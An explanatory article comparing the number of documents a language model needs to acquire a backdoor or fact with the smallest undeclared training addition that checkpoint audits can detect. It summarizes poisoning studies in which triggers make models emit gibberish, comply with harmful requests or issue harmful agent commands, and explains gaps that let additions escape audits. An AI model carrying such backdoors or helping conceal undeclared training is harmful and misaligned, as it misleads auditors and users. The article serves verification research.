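# How few hazardous documents a language model needs to learn from, and how few a checkpoint audit can detect

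## The claim being audited and the two quantities compared

Most of what a large language model can tell a user about chemistry, law or cookery comes from the large body of text it was trained on. Some developers therefore remove hazardous documents, such as material on biological weapons, before training begins. An outside auditor may want to check that a developer has done this.

Suppose a developer says that it excluded a whole class of hazardous documents from training. An auditor examines the data the developer declares it used and a series of copies of the model saved during training, and finds nothing wrong. Could the developer still have trained on enough of the excluded text to change what the model does or knows? The answer depends on the smallest amount of that text that would make a difference and the smallest amount of undeclared text that a check can detect.

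### How training works

A language model can be treated as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest phase of training, in which a program feeds the model text and adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at that position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. The loss is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2, and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. The average loss over a document measures how badly the model predicts that document. A model tends to have a lower loss on text it has recently trained on than on comparable unseen text, and several audit methods rely on this difference.

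Training proceeds by gradient steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of text, calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss on that batch, and changes all the weights at once. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and the training between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, trained a small model, the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, or about 8.8 billion tokens in total. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so each of the 18 segments covers roughly 490 million tokens.

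The same paper proposes that a developer hand over a training transcript, which consists of the declared data and their order, the training settings and the checkpoints. In principle, the auditor could rerun all of the training from the transcript and compare the results. But a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits, and small hardware irregularities would still keep two honest runs from ending with identical weights. Auditors must therefore use cheaper, partial checks. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient audit will almost certainly miss a false declaration that differs from the truth in only a few data points.

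### What developers say they exclude

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone can download, and made a fairly plain claim that it had excluded hazardous material from their training data. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the models on trillions of tokens of text and filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by a factor of about two. Because those datasets were only reduced, not excluded, their text belongs in the declared data, and an auditor who finds it there has proved nothing against OpenAI.

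Newer statements give an auditor less information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", but names no hazardous field and gives no amount removed. The form has three boxes for the quantity of text, and OpenAI ticked the largest, which begins at 10 trillion tokens. A difference of a billion tokens would not have changed the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes data filtering in one sentence, and the only purpose it mentions is reducing personal information. Meta likewise lists "filtering the data the model learns from" among the protections of Muse Spark, its model of April 2026.

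Outsiders have long found this frustrating. Stella Biderman, who leads the research nonprofit EleutherAI, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies could well be filtering, "and who knows if they do it".

The claim still matters because it can be used to justify releasing weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for open release. Thinking Machines Lab is more cautious. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes reducing dangerous capabilities through the choice of pretraining data as "an active research question rather than an established solution".

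A claim about pretraining does not cover the training that developers do afterward, including reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. The transcript audit of Choi and colleagues does not extend to reinforcement learning, because nobody can fix the data in advance.

### Three ways hazardous text can be present

A common kind of filter scores each document for how hazardous it looks, and the developer removes everything above a cut-off. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested six such scorers at Anthropic on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. The best reached 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged documents that are hazardous with the share of hazardous documents that the scorer flags; 1 is perfect. It took too much compute to run over a whole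 pretraining corpus, so they used a smaller scorer that reached 0.94. They also tried the better scorer as a second stage after the smaller one, but the model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. If they are right, a high test score is a poor guide to how much hazardous text remains.

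Some filters have gaps by design. The filter in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* passes a document to a classifier only if it contains two or more blocked terms. This saves a great deal of computing, but the classifier never checks the other documents.

So hazardous text can be present simply because the filter missed it. The developer has then listed its data truthfully but is mistaken about what they contain. An auditor can find such text by scanning the declared data with a different classifier or a list of terms, or by reading a sample. The scan will also make errors, but it covers the data that contain the text, and it requires no checkpoints.

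In an *undeclared addition*, the developer trains on the declared data and also on text that the transcript does not list. No scan of the declared data can find the added text, because it is not there. The memorization test of Choi and colleagues, which looks in the checkpoints for traces of particular documents, also fails because the auditor does not know which documents to try.

A developer might also train on undeclared documents in place of some declared ones. The scan misses this *substitution* too. Unlike a plain addition, a substitution keeps the amount of training equal to the declared amount, so the weights need not move suspiciously far. But it leaves some declared documents unused, and an auditor can test for that.

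*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that an auditor would need to establish. Precision means that the developer used the data it disclosed, and recall means that it disclosed all the data it used. Adding undisclosed data violates recall, while substituting it for disclosed data violates both. Hazardous text that the filter missed violates neither, so a transcript can be completely accurate while the claim of exclusion is false. Recall is much harder to verify than precision, a point Shen and colleagues make about the case where the auditor does not know what to test for.

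*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same division on a far larger scale. It separates checking that a state's declared uses of computing power follow the rules from checking that the state has no undeclared uses. The second task would involve accounting for the use of known data centres and searching for hidden ones. But the paper is about detecting the use of thousands of chips for months, and a few thousand extra documents in an otherwise honest training run would use too little computing power to be noticed.

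### Two thresholds, neither of them one number

The *acquisition threshold* is the smallest amount of text after which a model shows a given behaviour, fact or skill. The *detection threshold* is the smallest undeclared addition that a check finds at a stated false-alarm rate and probability of success. If the acquisition threshold is lower, an addition between the two is large enough for the model to learn from but too small for the auditor to count on finding it, though the auditor may still find it by luck.

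The acquisition threshold depends on what the model is to learn, so no single figure can describe it. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, and about 250 documents have been enough to implant one in published experiments. A model may learn a single fact from repeated exposures, where an exposure is one occasion on which training shows the model that fact or document. A whole field of knowledge has many parts, and a model learns it by degrees, so the threshold also depends on the choice of test and pass mark. A model may answer multiple-choice questions correctly well before it can give anyone practical help.

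The detection threshold depends on the check, and first of all on how many false alarms the auditor will accept. Choi and colleagues require a valid audit to accept an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δs are small. Because of hardware noise, an auditor who retrains a segment from its starting checkpoint cannot exactly reproduce the reported weights, and must decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate. A larger tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more small additions go undetected. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of tests. In an honest run of 18 segments, like the GPT-2 run above, a test with a false-alarm rate of 1% per segment would raise at least one alarm about 17% of the time, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.17).

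Coverage matters as much as sensitivity. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the auditor can retrain only a few segments. If an addition lies in just one of the 18 segments and the auditor retrains three at random, even a perfect test has only a one in six chance of finding it. A claim that a method detects additions of a given size is therefore incomplete without the method's false alarm rate, its detection rate, and the share of the training run it examined.

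### Documents, exposures, tokens, shares and steps

The thresholds must be in the same unit to be compared, but the literature expresses them in different units. Suppose a training run covers one trillion tokens in a million steps of a million tokens each, with a checkpoint every 10,000 steps. Each segment between checkpoints holds 10 billion tokens. Suppose also that the developer adds 1,000 undeclared documents of 1,000 tokens each and shows each one to the model ten times.

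| Unit | Size of the same addition |
|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 |
| Exposures | 10,000 |
| Tokens processed | 10 million |
| Share of the whole run | 0.001% |
| Share of one segment, if all of it falls there | 0.1% |
| Steps' worth of text | 10 |

All six figures are correct, but they leave very different impressions, and a reader cannot convert one into another without more information. Ten thousand exposures might mean 10,000 different documents shown once each or one document shown 10,000 times. The token count could be the same in both cases, but there is no reason to expect the model to learn the same thing from them.

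The choice between counting documents and measuring their share of the training data is the one most likely to mislead. Choi and colleagues define ruling out data from a forbidden source in terms of a ratio: the auditor confirms that training on *n* declared points did not include a further *kn* points from elsewhere. If *k* is one in a thousand, a run on a million documents could conceal just under a thousand others, and a run on a billion just under a million, with the auditor's test performing equally well in both. The larger run is therefore much less protected if the behaviour in question needs a fixed number of documents whatever the size of the run, but the two are equally protected if it needs a fixed share.

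Steps are the hardest unit to compare between training runs, because developers choose their own batch sizes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's filter, reports that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of later training on hazardous text. That is 30,000 tokens a step. In the GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues, 10,000 steps cover 4.9 billion tokens, about sixteen times as much text.

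## How few documents implant a triggered behaviour

A backdoor is easy to measure because a tester who knows the trigger phrase can compare the model's output with and without it. Most of the evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an outsider plants "poisoned documents" on the web in the hope that a developer will train on them. An auditor suspects the developer instead, but a model learns the same thing from a document regardless of who put it there.

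### Why the early percentages were hard to read

Before 2025, work on pretraining usually gave the amount of poisoned text as a percentage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch, with poisoned text making up 0.1% of the tokens. They tried four behaviours in separate models. Three had a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the private contents of a prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, which had no trigger, biased the model's answers to comparisons, for instance towards one brand of printer. After further training to turn the models into chatbots, they could still measure an effect for every behaviour except compliance with harmful requests. They also tested gibberish, the most successful of the four, with less poisoned text, and it still worked at 0.001% of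 the tokens.

All of these models trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens and 0.001% always meant one million. The results therefore didn't show whether the effect depended on the share of poisoned text or the amount. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be a hundred times as much text.

### Seventy-two models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, distinguished between the two readings by fixing the number of poisoned documents and varying the length of the run. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the runs ranged from 6 billion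 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each run's training data and repeated every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model responds to the phrase with gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. They had each model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because text at that level is noticeably degraded. If perplexity is normally 20, a rise of 50 increases the average loss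 from 3.0 to 4.2.

The cut-off of 50 is a judgement about quality, but the exact value makes little difference, because perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents and never rose sharply with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The share fell more than twentyfold, but the outcome stayed much the same. The documents also contained less text than the GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used to test their audit processed in a single step.

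The threshold for the larger models is probably not far above 100. In charts published with the study by Anthropic, one of the institutions behind it, the models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights behave normally until they have been trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then perplexity climbs steeply. A run with 100 documents therefore stopped about where the climb would have begun, so 100 is not a comfortable margin of safety for an auditor. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250 documents. It also had the weakest backdoor at 250 documents, with perplexity rising by about 240, compared with 400 or more in the other models.

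The larger models had more weights as well as more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could hide a real diluting effect of clean text. The extra runs on half and double the data help separate the two effects by changing the amount of clean text fourfold while the model stays the same size. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues nonetheless allow that clean data may dilute the poison slightly and that greater model size may offset this.

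Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models. It is also untested in much longer training runs. A run of 10 trillion tokens would be 38 times as long as the longest one tested, and if 250 documents were still enough, poisoned text would make up about one token in 24 million.

### What changes the count

Souly and colleagues ran experiments that needed less compute to test how much the result depended on gibberish and on the random scattering. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights and public intermediate checkpoints, and resumed its training from the halfway point with some poisoned samples mixed in. The trigger now made the model switch from English to German, which is a more specific change than a collapse into nonsense because the German has to make sense. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended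 on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen.

The amount of clean text the model had already trained on also made little difference. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way, about halfway and almost all the way through Pythia's original training, and trained each on batches of only poisoned samples. Four such batches produced a high attack success rate in every case.

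But a batch held 1,024 samples, so four batches held about 4,100, sixteen times the 250 documents that had been enough for gibberish. Part of the gap may come from the change of behaviour, and part certainly comes from putting so many poisoned samples in each batch. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples into each batch, the model needed to see more of them in total before the backdoor worked. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned text. If so, it would learn less from a thousand similar samples in one step than from the same thousand spread over many steps. The number of documents needed therefore depends partly on how they are spread over training.

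Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples, needed fewer poisoned examples. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. When Souly and colleagues increased the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned ones needed barely changed. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The switch to German succeeded more than 80% of the time once the set included 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether it held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 in total.

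They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results:

success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

*n* is the total number of examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. As *β* grows, the exponent 0.9^*β* shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 1. Under this formula, increasing *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only about five. For the pretraining experiments on Pythia, the best formula did not include *n*. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact shape is less certain than the weak dependence on *n*.

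The learning rate, which scales how far each training step moves the weights, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 20 no longer worked, although 100 did. "Near-constant" in their title therefore means constant as the clean data grow, but the number can still vary several-fold with settings that the developer chooses.

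Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) later found a much higher threshold in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model 161 times to take an unwanted action on a trigger. They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the data did not, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Results near the threshold depended on chance, with four runs that differed only in their random seed ending with success rates between 23% and 99.7%. An acquisition threshold is therefore better understood as the number of poisoned examples at which success becomes likely than as a fixed cutoff for every run.

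### Whether the behaviour survives later training

All of these counts describe a model soon after it has learned the behaviour, and most models then go through a good deal more training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates efficiency from persistence. Efficiency, which the figure of 250 documents measures, relates success to the amount of poisoned data. Persistence is how well the behaviour holds up under further training, defences or a change of task.

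When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoor's switch to German slowly became less reliable. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples, but they compared only three cases and drew no general rule. In another test, they inserted five fully poisoned batches just before the end of Pythia's 143,000 steps, and the backdoor still worked some of the time when training finished. That model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard benchmarks, so an auditor who ran only those benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

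Training aimed at the behaviour removes much more of it. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In Pythia the backdoor almost disappeared, and in GPT-3.5 a hundred such examples cut its success rate to below 30%. But the examples corrected exactly the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to choose them. Souly and colleagues therefore say they have not assessed whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Zhang and colleagues had already found that triggered gibberish survives post-training, but their largest models, with 7 billion weights, had trained on less data than the usual ratio of data to weights calls for.

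The fullest test so far is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They put poisoned text only in the pretraining data. The later training used clean example conversations, clean data on people's preferences between answers, and clean tasks with an automatic score. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a fixed harmful command when it met the trigger. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the command appeared in at least one attempt.

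The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, with the more effective of two kinds of trigger. The rate had been 92.0% after the first of three post-training stages, so the later two did not reduce it. The rates for the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. With the less effective kind of trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

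But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with the weaker trigger and one run at each level. With 2,500 documents (about 500,000 tokens), the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. A run with twenty times as much poisoned text gave 0.8%, so chance strongly affects rates this low. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that some trace of the backdoor remained.

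Ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, with slightly more text in total, left a behaviour that appeared for about 1.4% of prompts, given 32 attempts at each. The behaviour, the later training and the measure of success all differ between the two experiments, so we cannot tell which of them weakened the result, but 250 documents are not always enough to implant a lasting backdoor. Whether 1.4% counts as acquisition depends on the use. It is useless to someone who needs the model to react on demand, but might be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable because success rose with model size in every setting, but the largest model they tested had 4 billion weights.

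### Why a backdoor count is not a knowledge count

In the experiments, 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor in a 13-billion-weight model, but this does not support the conclusion that 250 documents on a dangerous subject could teach the model that subject.

All 250 poisoned documents taught a single association, between one phrase and gibberish. The gibberish differed from document to document, but the model didn't need to remember any of it. For tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, the best prediction gives every token the same probability, for an average loss of log 200,000, or about 12.2. Once the model has learned to spread its probabilities widely after the trigger, it can learn nothing more from the text. Each further document reinforces the same association, and the small changes to the weights presumably add up because they point in much the same direction.

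Documents about a subject do not repeat one lesson in this way. If 250 of them each state a different fact, the model sees each fact only once. If a subject consists of *m* independent facts and the model must see each one *k* times, it needs *mk* exposures. For 1,000 facts and 100 exposures each, that is 100,000 exposures, or 10,000 documents if each document covers ten of the facts. These numbers are only an illustration, and separate research covers how many exposures a fact takes. Real facts are also not independent, so a model that knows some of a subject may learn the rest faster. Even so, the total depends on *m*, which equals one in a backdoor experiment.

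In the other triggered behaviours, the model could already do what the trigger called for. Pythia could write some German before it was poisoned, and fine-tuning taught Llama when to answer a harmful request, using whatever it had already learned about the answer. In both cases the poisoned samples connected a new cue to an old ability. A developer who filters its pretraining data hopes that the model lacks the ability, in which case a cue would have nothing to trigger. The agents of Hu and colleagues come closer to learning something new, because they had to reproduce a particular command, but it was one fixed string. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviours that go beyond a memorized string would be as persistent.

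A small addition of hazardous text could still be harmful. A model may already know most of a subject from permitted sources and lack only a few details. In that case *m* is small, and a modest number of documents might supply the missing details. The finding that the length of the training run hardly matters could also apply to facts, since if *k* does not grow with the amount of other text, neither does *mk*. But researchers would have to establish this directly.

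Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a study of medical misinformation in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 that is closer to this question than the work on gibberish. According to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 generated articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8%. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Checking the model's answers against a structured database of biomedical knowledge caught 91.9% of the harmful ones.

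Alber and colleagues used eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish, and got a modest shift in what the model tended to write. One would expect this if many different claims have to share the poisoned text. The result is an imperfect guide to excluded knowledge, because false claims about vaccines compete with many true ones elsewhere in the data, whereas a corpus from which a developer has removed a hazardous subject may contain little that contradicts an added document. This competition would make misinformation harder to teach than a true but missing fact. A rise in harmful answers also does not measure how much the model has learned, because a model can repeat a false claim without being able to use it.

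For some effects, the percentage of corrupted data remains the right measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data without a trigger or target behaviour and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed *Cε^a*, where *ε* is the corrupted share and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with model size and training length, but the damage always depended on the share, and Halder and colleagues needed larger shares than backdoor studies do. The effect of a few hundred documents in a trillion-token run would be too small to detect with this measurement. Learning a subject differs from both backdoors and general corruption because it involves many specific associations and no general loss of quality,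 so we can't assume that it requires either a fixed count or a fixed share.

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours take more data to implant. Anthropic says earlier work found it harder to make models insert flaws into code or bypass safety guardrails than to make them produce gibberish. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one million tokens were enough to implant gibberish that survived post-training, but 100 million tokens failed to produce lasting compliance with harmful requests in models of the same sizes trained on the same amount of data. Complexity may not fully explain the difference, because post-training taught the models to refuse harmful requests but included no comparable training against gibberish. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their models were too weak to answer harmful requests coherently, in which case a more capable model might have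 learned the behaviour from the same text.

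## How many exposures a model needs to learn a fact

To learn a fact, a model must store a specific detail, such as a date or a place name, and produce it when a prompt calls for it. The illustration at the end of the last section assumed that this takes 100 exposures. That number is hard to check with ordinary training data because the same fact may appear on thousands of pages in different words. Several groups of researchers have therefore invented facts that appear nowhere else and inserted them into training data a known number of times.

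### What a single exposure does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked step by step how a model learns facts. They resumed training from checkpoints of OLMo, an open model whose developers also publish its training data in order. They added 120 passages to the training data, written by GPT-4 about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. A third of the passages appeared ten times in identical words, a third ten times in different words, and a third only once. The repeats came 100 steps apart. After 1,000 steps, they trained the model on ordinary text alone for another 1,500.

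At each step they gave the model the beginning of a sentence and recorded the log probability of the right ending (log *p*, the loss with its sign reversed). They tested three depths of learning. The verbatim test used a sentence copied from the passage, and the reworded test stated the same fact in other words. The combined test required the model to put together several sentences of the passage, and used as few of the passage's words as possible.

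The log probability of the right ending rose within a few steps of each exposure and then began to fall. If the next exposure came before the gain had disappeared, the new gain added to what was left of the old one. The gain was largest in the verbatim test and smallest in the combined test, and it was larger in a model with 7 billion weights than in one with 1 billion. But a checkpoint that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion.

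Identical passages produced larger gains than reworded ones, even in the reworded and combined tests, but those gains faded faster. By 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the two groups were at about the same level. An audit that counts only exact copies of a document would therefore miss reworded passages that teach the fact about as well.

### How the gain fades

Chang and colleagues measured the share *R* of the total gain that remained *t* steps after its peak. It fell in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of *t*:

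*R*(*t*₂) − *R*(*t*₁) ≈ −*a* log₁₀(*t*₂/*t*₁)

Each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure removes the same share, *a*, of the original gain. For the 7-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens, *a* was 0.25 in the verbatim test with identical passages and 0.21 with reworded ones. In the combined test it was 0.20 and 0.15, respectively, so the knowledge the model was slowest to gain at that checkpoint was also the slowest to fade.

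Suppose a model starts with a log probability of −6 for the right answer, which is a probability of about 0.25%, and one exposure raises the log probability by 0.5. The −6 and the 0.5 are made up, but the table uses the measured rate of 0.21.

| Steps since the exposure | Share of the gain left | Log probability | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −5.50 | 0.41% |
| 10 | 79% | −5.61 | 0.37% |
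| 100 | 58% | −5.71 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 37% | −5.82 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 16% | −5.92 | 0.27% |
| 58,000 | 0% | −6.00 | 0.25% |

Now suppose the model sees the fact every 100 steps, and each exposure produces a gain of 0.5 that fades on the same schedule. Just after the tenth exposure, the gains add up to about 2.5, and the probability of the right answer is 3%. Without forgetting, they would add up to 5, and the probability would be 37%. The model needs 28 exposures to reach an even chance of answering correctly, compared with 11 if it forgot nothing.

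If the exposures come 10,000 steps apart, the model never learns the fact. The gain from the first exposure has gone by the time the seventh arrives, and the total stays below 0.7 however long training continues. With these numbers, the exposures can be at most about 530 steps apart, which is about 2 billion tokens in OLMo's batches of 4 million. The example simplifies by applying the formula to each exposure separately, whereas Chang and colleagues fitted it to the whole gain after the last one. It still shows how a number of exposures that is enough in a short run could be too few in a long one.

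Chang and colleagues also estimated how far apart exposures can be before they stop adding up, by extending their fitted line to the point where no gain remains. For the 7-billion-weight model's checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, the line reached zero after about 105 billion tokens in the verbatim test with identical passages, and after about 230 billion with reworded ones. Across all of that model's checkpoints and tests, the estimates ranged from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. Most estimates for the smaller model were below 100 billion. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the interval for the larger model shrank to between 2 and 9 billion tokens.

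These are long extrapolations, since training continued for only about 6 billion tokens after the last insertion. Chang and colleagues say the real threshold may differ and probably varies by fact. In the worked example, the longest spacing that still leads to a correct answer is about a hundredth of the spacing at which gains stop accumulating. Chang and colleagues did not test whether the model could generate the right answer, so their experiment shows how exposures accumulate but not how many are enough.

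### Counts from invented facts

The usual starting point for exposure counts is Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights only on these biographies, and calculated how many bits of the information each model had stored. A birthplace chosen at random from 200 cities contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and a whole biography without the name contains about 47.6 bits.

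The models could store about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per weight after 100. This held for a wide range of model sizes and shapes, and the wording of the biographies made little difference to the amount stored. The 1,000 exposures could be 1,000 differently worded paragraphs seen once each or a single paragraph seen 1,000 times.

The 1,000 figure is the number of exposures a model needs to fill its memory, not the number it needs to learn a single fact. Models with spare capacity learned nearly everything. At 1,000 exposures, this happened whenever the biographies held less than about 1.8 bits per weight, and Allen-Zhu and Li report the same pattern in their other settings. A thousand hazardous facts of 50 bits each would take up 50,000 bits, while a model with 7 billion weights can store 7 billion bits at 1 bit per weight. Lack of space alone would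 therefore not keep it from learning those facts in 100 exposures.

A model might need more exposures to learn a fact when other text competes with it. In one set of experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li took an eighth of the training tokens from the biographies they were measuring and the rest from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. After 100 exposures to the measured biographies, the models had stored a twentieth as much knowledge from them as models trained without the extra text. After 300 exposures, they had stored a third as much as those models had after 100, and after 1,000 they had still stored slightly less.

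But when the extra text repeatedly described only 1,000 people, it did no harm. A distinctive marker at the start of each useful biography also reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The number of exposures a fact needs thus depends on what else the model is learning and how easily it can distinguish that fact from the rest. Web text contains both facts repeated many times and facts that appear once, so its effect probably falls between these cases.

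Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) come closer to ordinary pretraining in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice made from celery stalks, and expressed each one in hundreds of short documents that read like blog posts, advertisements or forum replies. They trained models with 360 million weights on web text mixed with these documents, and tested each fact with five multiple-choice questions that did not appear in training.

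Accuracy was 34% with no exposures, compared with 25% for guessing. It rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at 96% near 1,000. Gaber and colleagues describe the curve as roughly logarithmic. An exactly logarithmic curve between those endpoints would give about 61% at 20 exposures and 75% at 100. These intermediate figures are only interpolations, but they illustrate why such a curve has no single threshold. Twenty exposures might be enough if the model only has to do clearly better than guessing, but it would need several hundred to be reliable.

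The documents averaged about 20 tokens, so 1,000 exposures to one fact totaled 20,000 tokens, or 0.0003% of the 7.2 billion in the run. The exposures were about 7 million tokens apart on average, which left little time for forgetting between them. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, 1,000 evenly spread exposures would be 10 billion tokens apart, and this experiment does not show whether they would still be enough.

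The choice of facts also affected the curve. When Gaber and colleagues repeated the measurement with invented people who had common first and last names, accuracy began at 60% and levelled off around 87%. They suspect that the models had learned about real people with the same names, or that the questions were poorer. An auditor who measured only the final score could easily attribute correct answers to the inserted documents when they came from elsewhere or from good guesses.

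### Counts from natural text

Researchers who study real facts have to estimate afterwards how many times a model saw each one. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models of about 170 million to 430 million weights on English Wikipedia. They counted a sentence as an exposure if it named both things that a fact connects, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. To test the models, they turned each possible answer into a sentence and checked whether the model gave the true sentence the highest probability.

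The models recalled 79% to 89% of the facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, but only 26% to 33% of the rest. This looks like a threshold at about a thousand, but the lower group lumps together facts that appeared once with facts that appeared 1,000 times. Christoph and colleagues preferred to fit a smooth curve for the probability of a correct answer after *x* counted sentences:

*F*(*x*) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + *x*)^*α*

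A higher *α* means the model learns more from each sentence. It ranged from 0.084 for the weakest model to 0.120 for the strongest. By this formula, the strongest model has a 50% chance of answering correctly after about 110 sentences, and the weakest after about 840. To reach a 60% chance, the strongest model needs about 710 sentences, more than six times as many as for 50%.

The counts are also unreliable. A sentence can mention an aircraft and its manufacturer without saying that one built the other, and this method misses facts stated over two sentences. Models also learn from related facts. For example, someone who knows that a person has a Portuguese name and played for Lisbon can make a good guess at their nationality. Christoph and colleagues point out that a model may answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later, so there is no clear moment when it learns the fact.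 Facts that come up often may also be easier to guess, in which case the extra exposures don't explain all of the correlation between frequency and recall.

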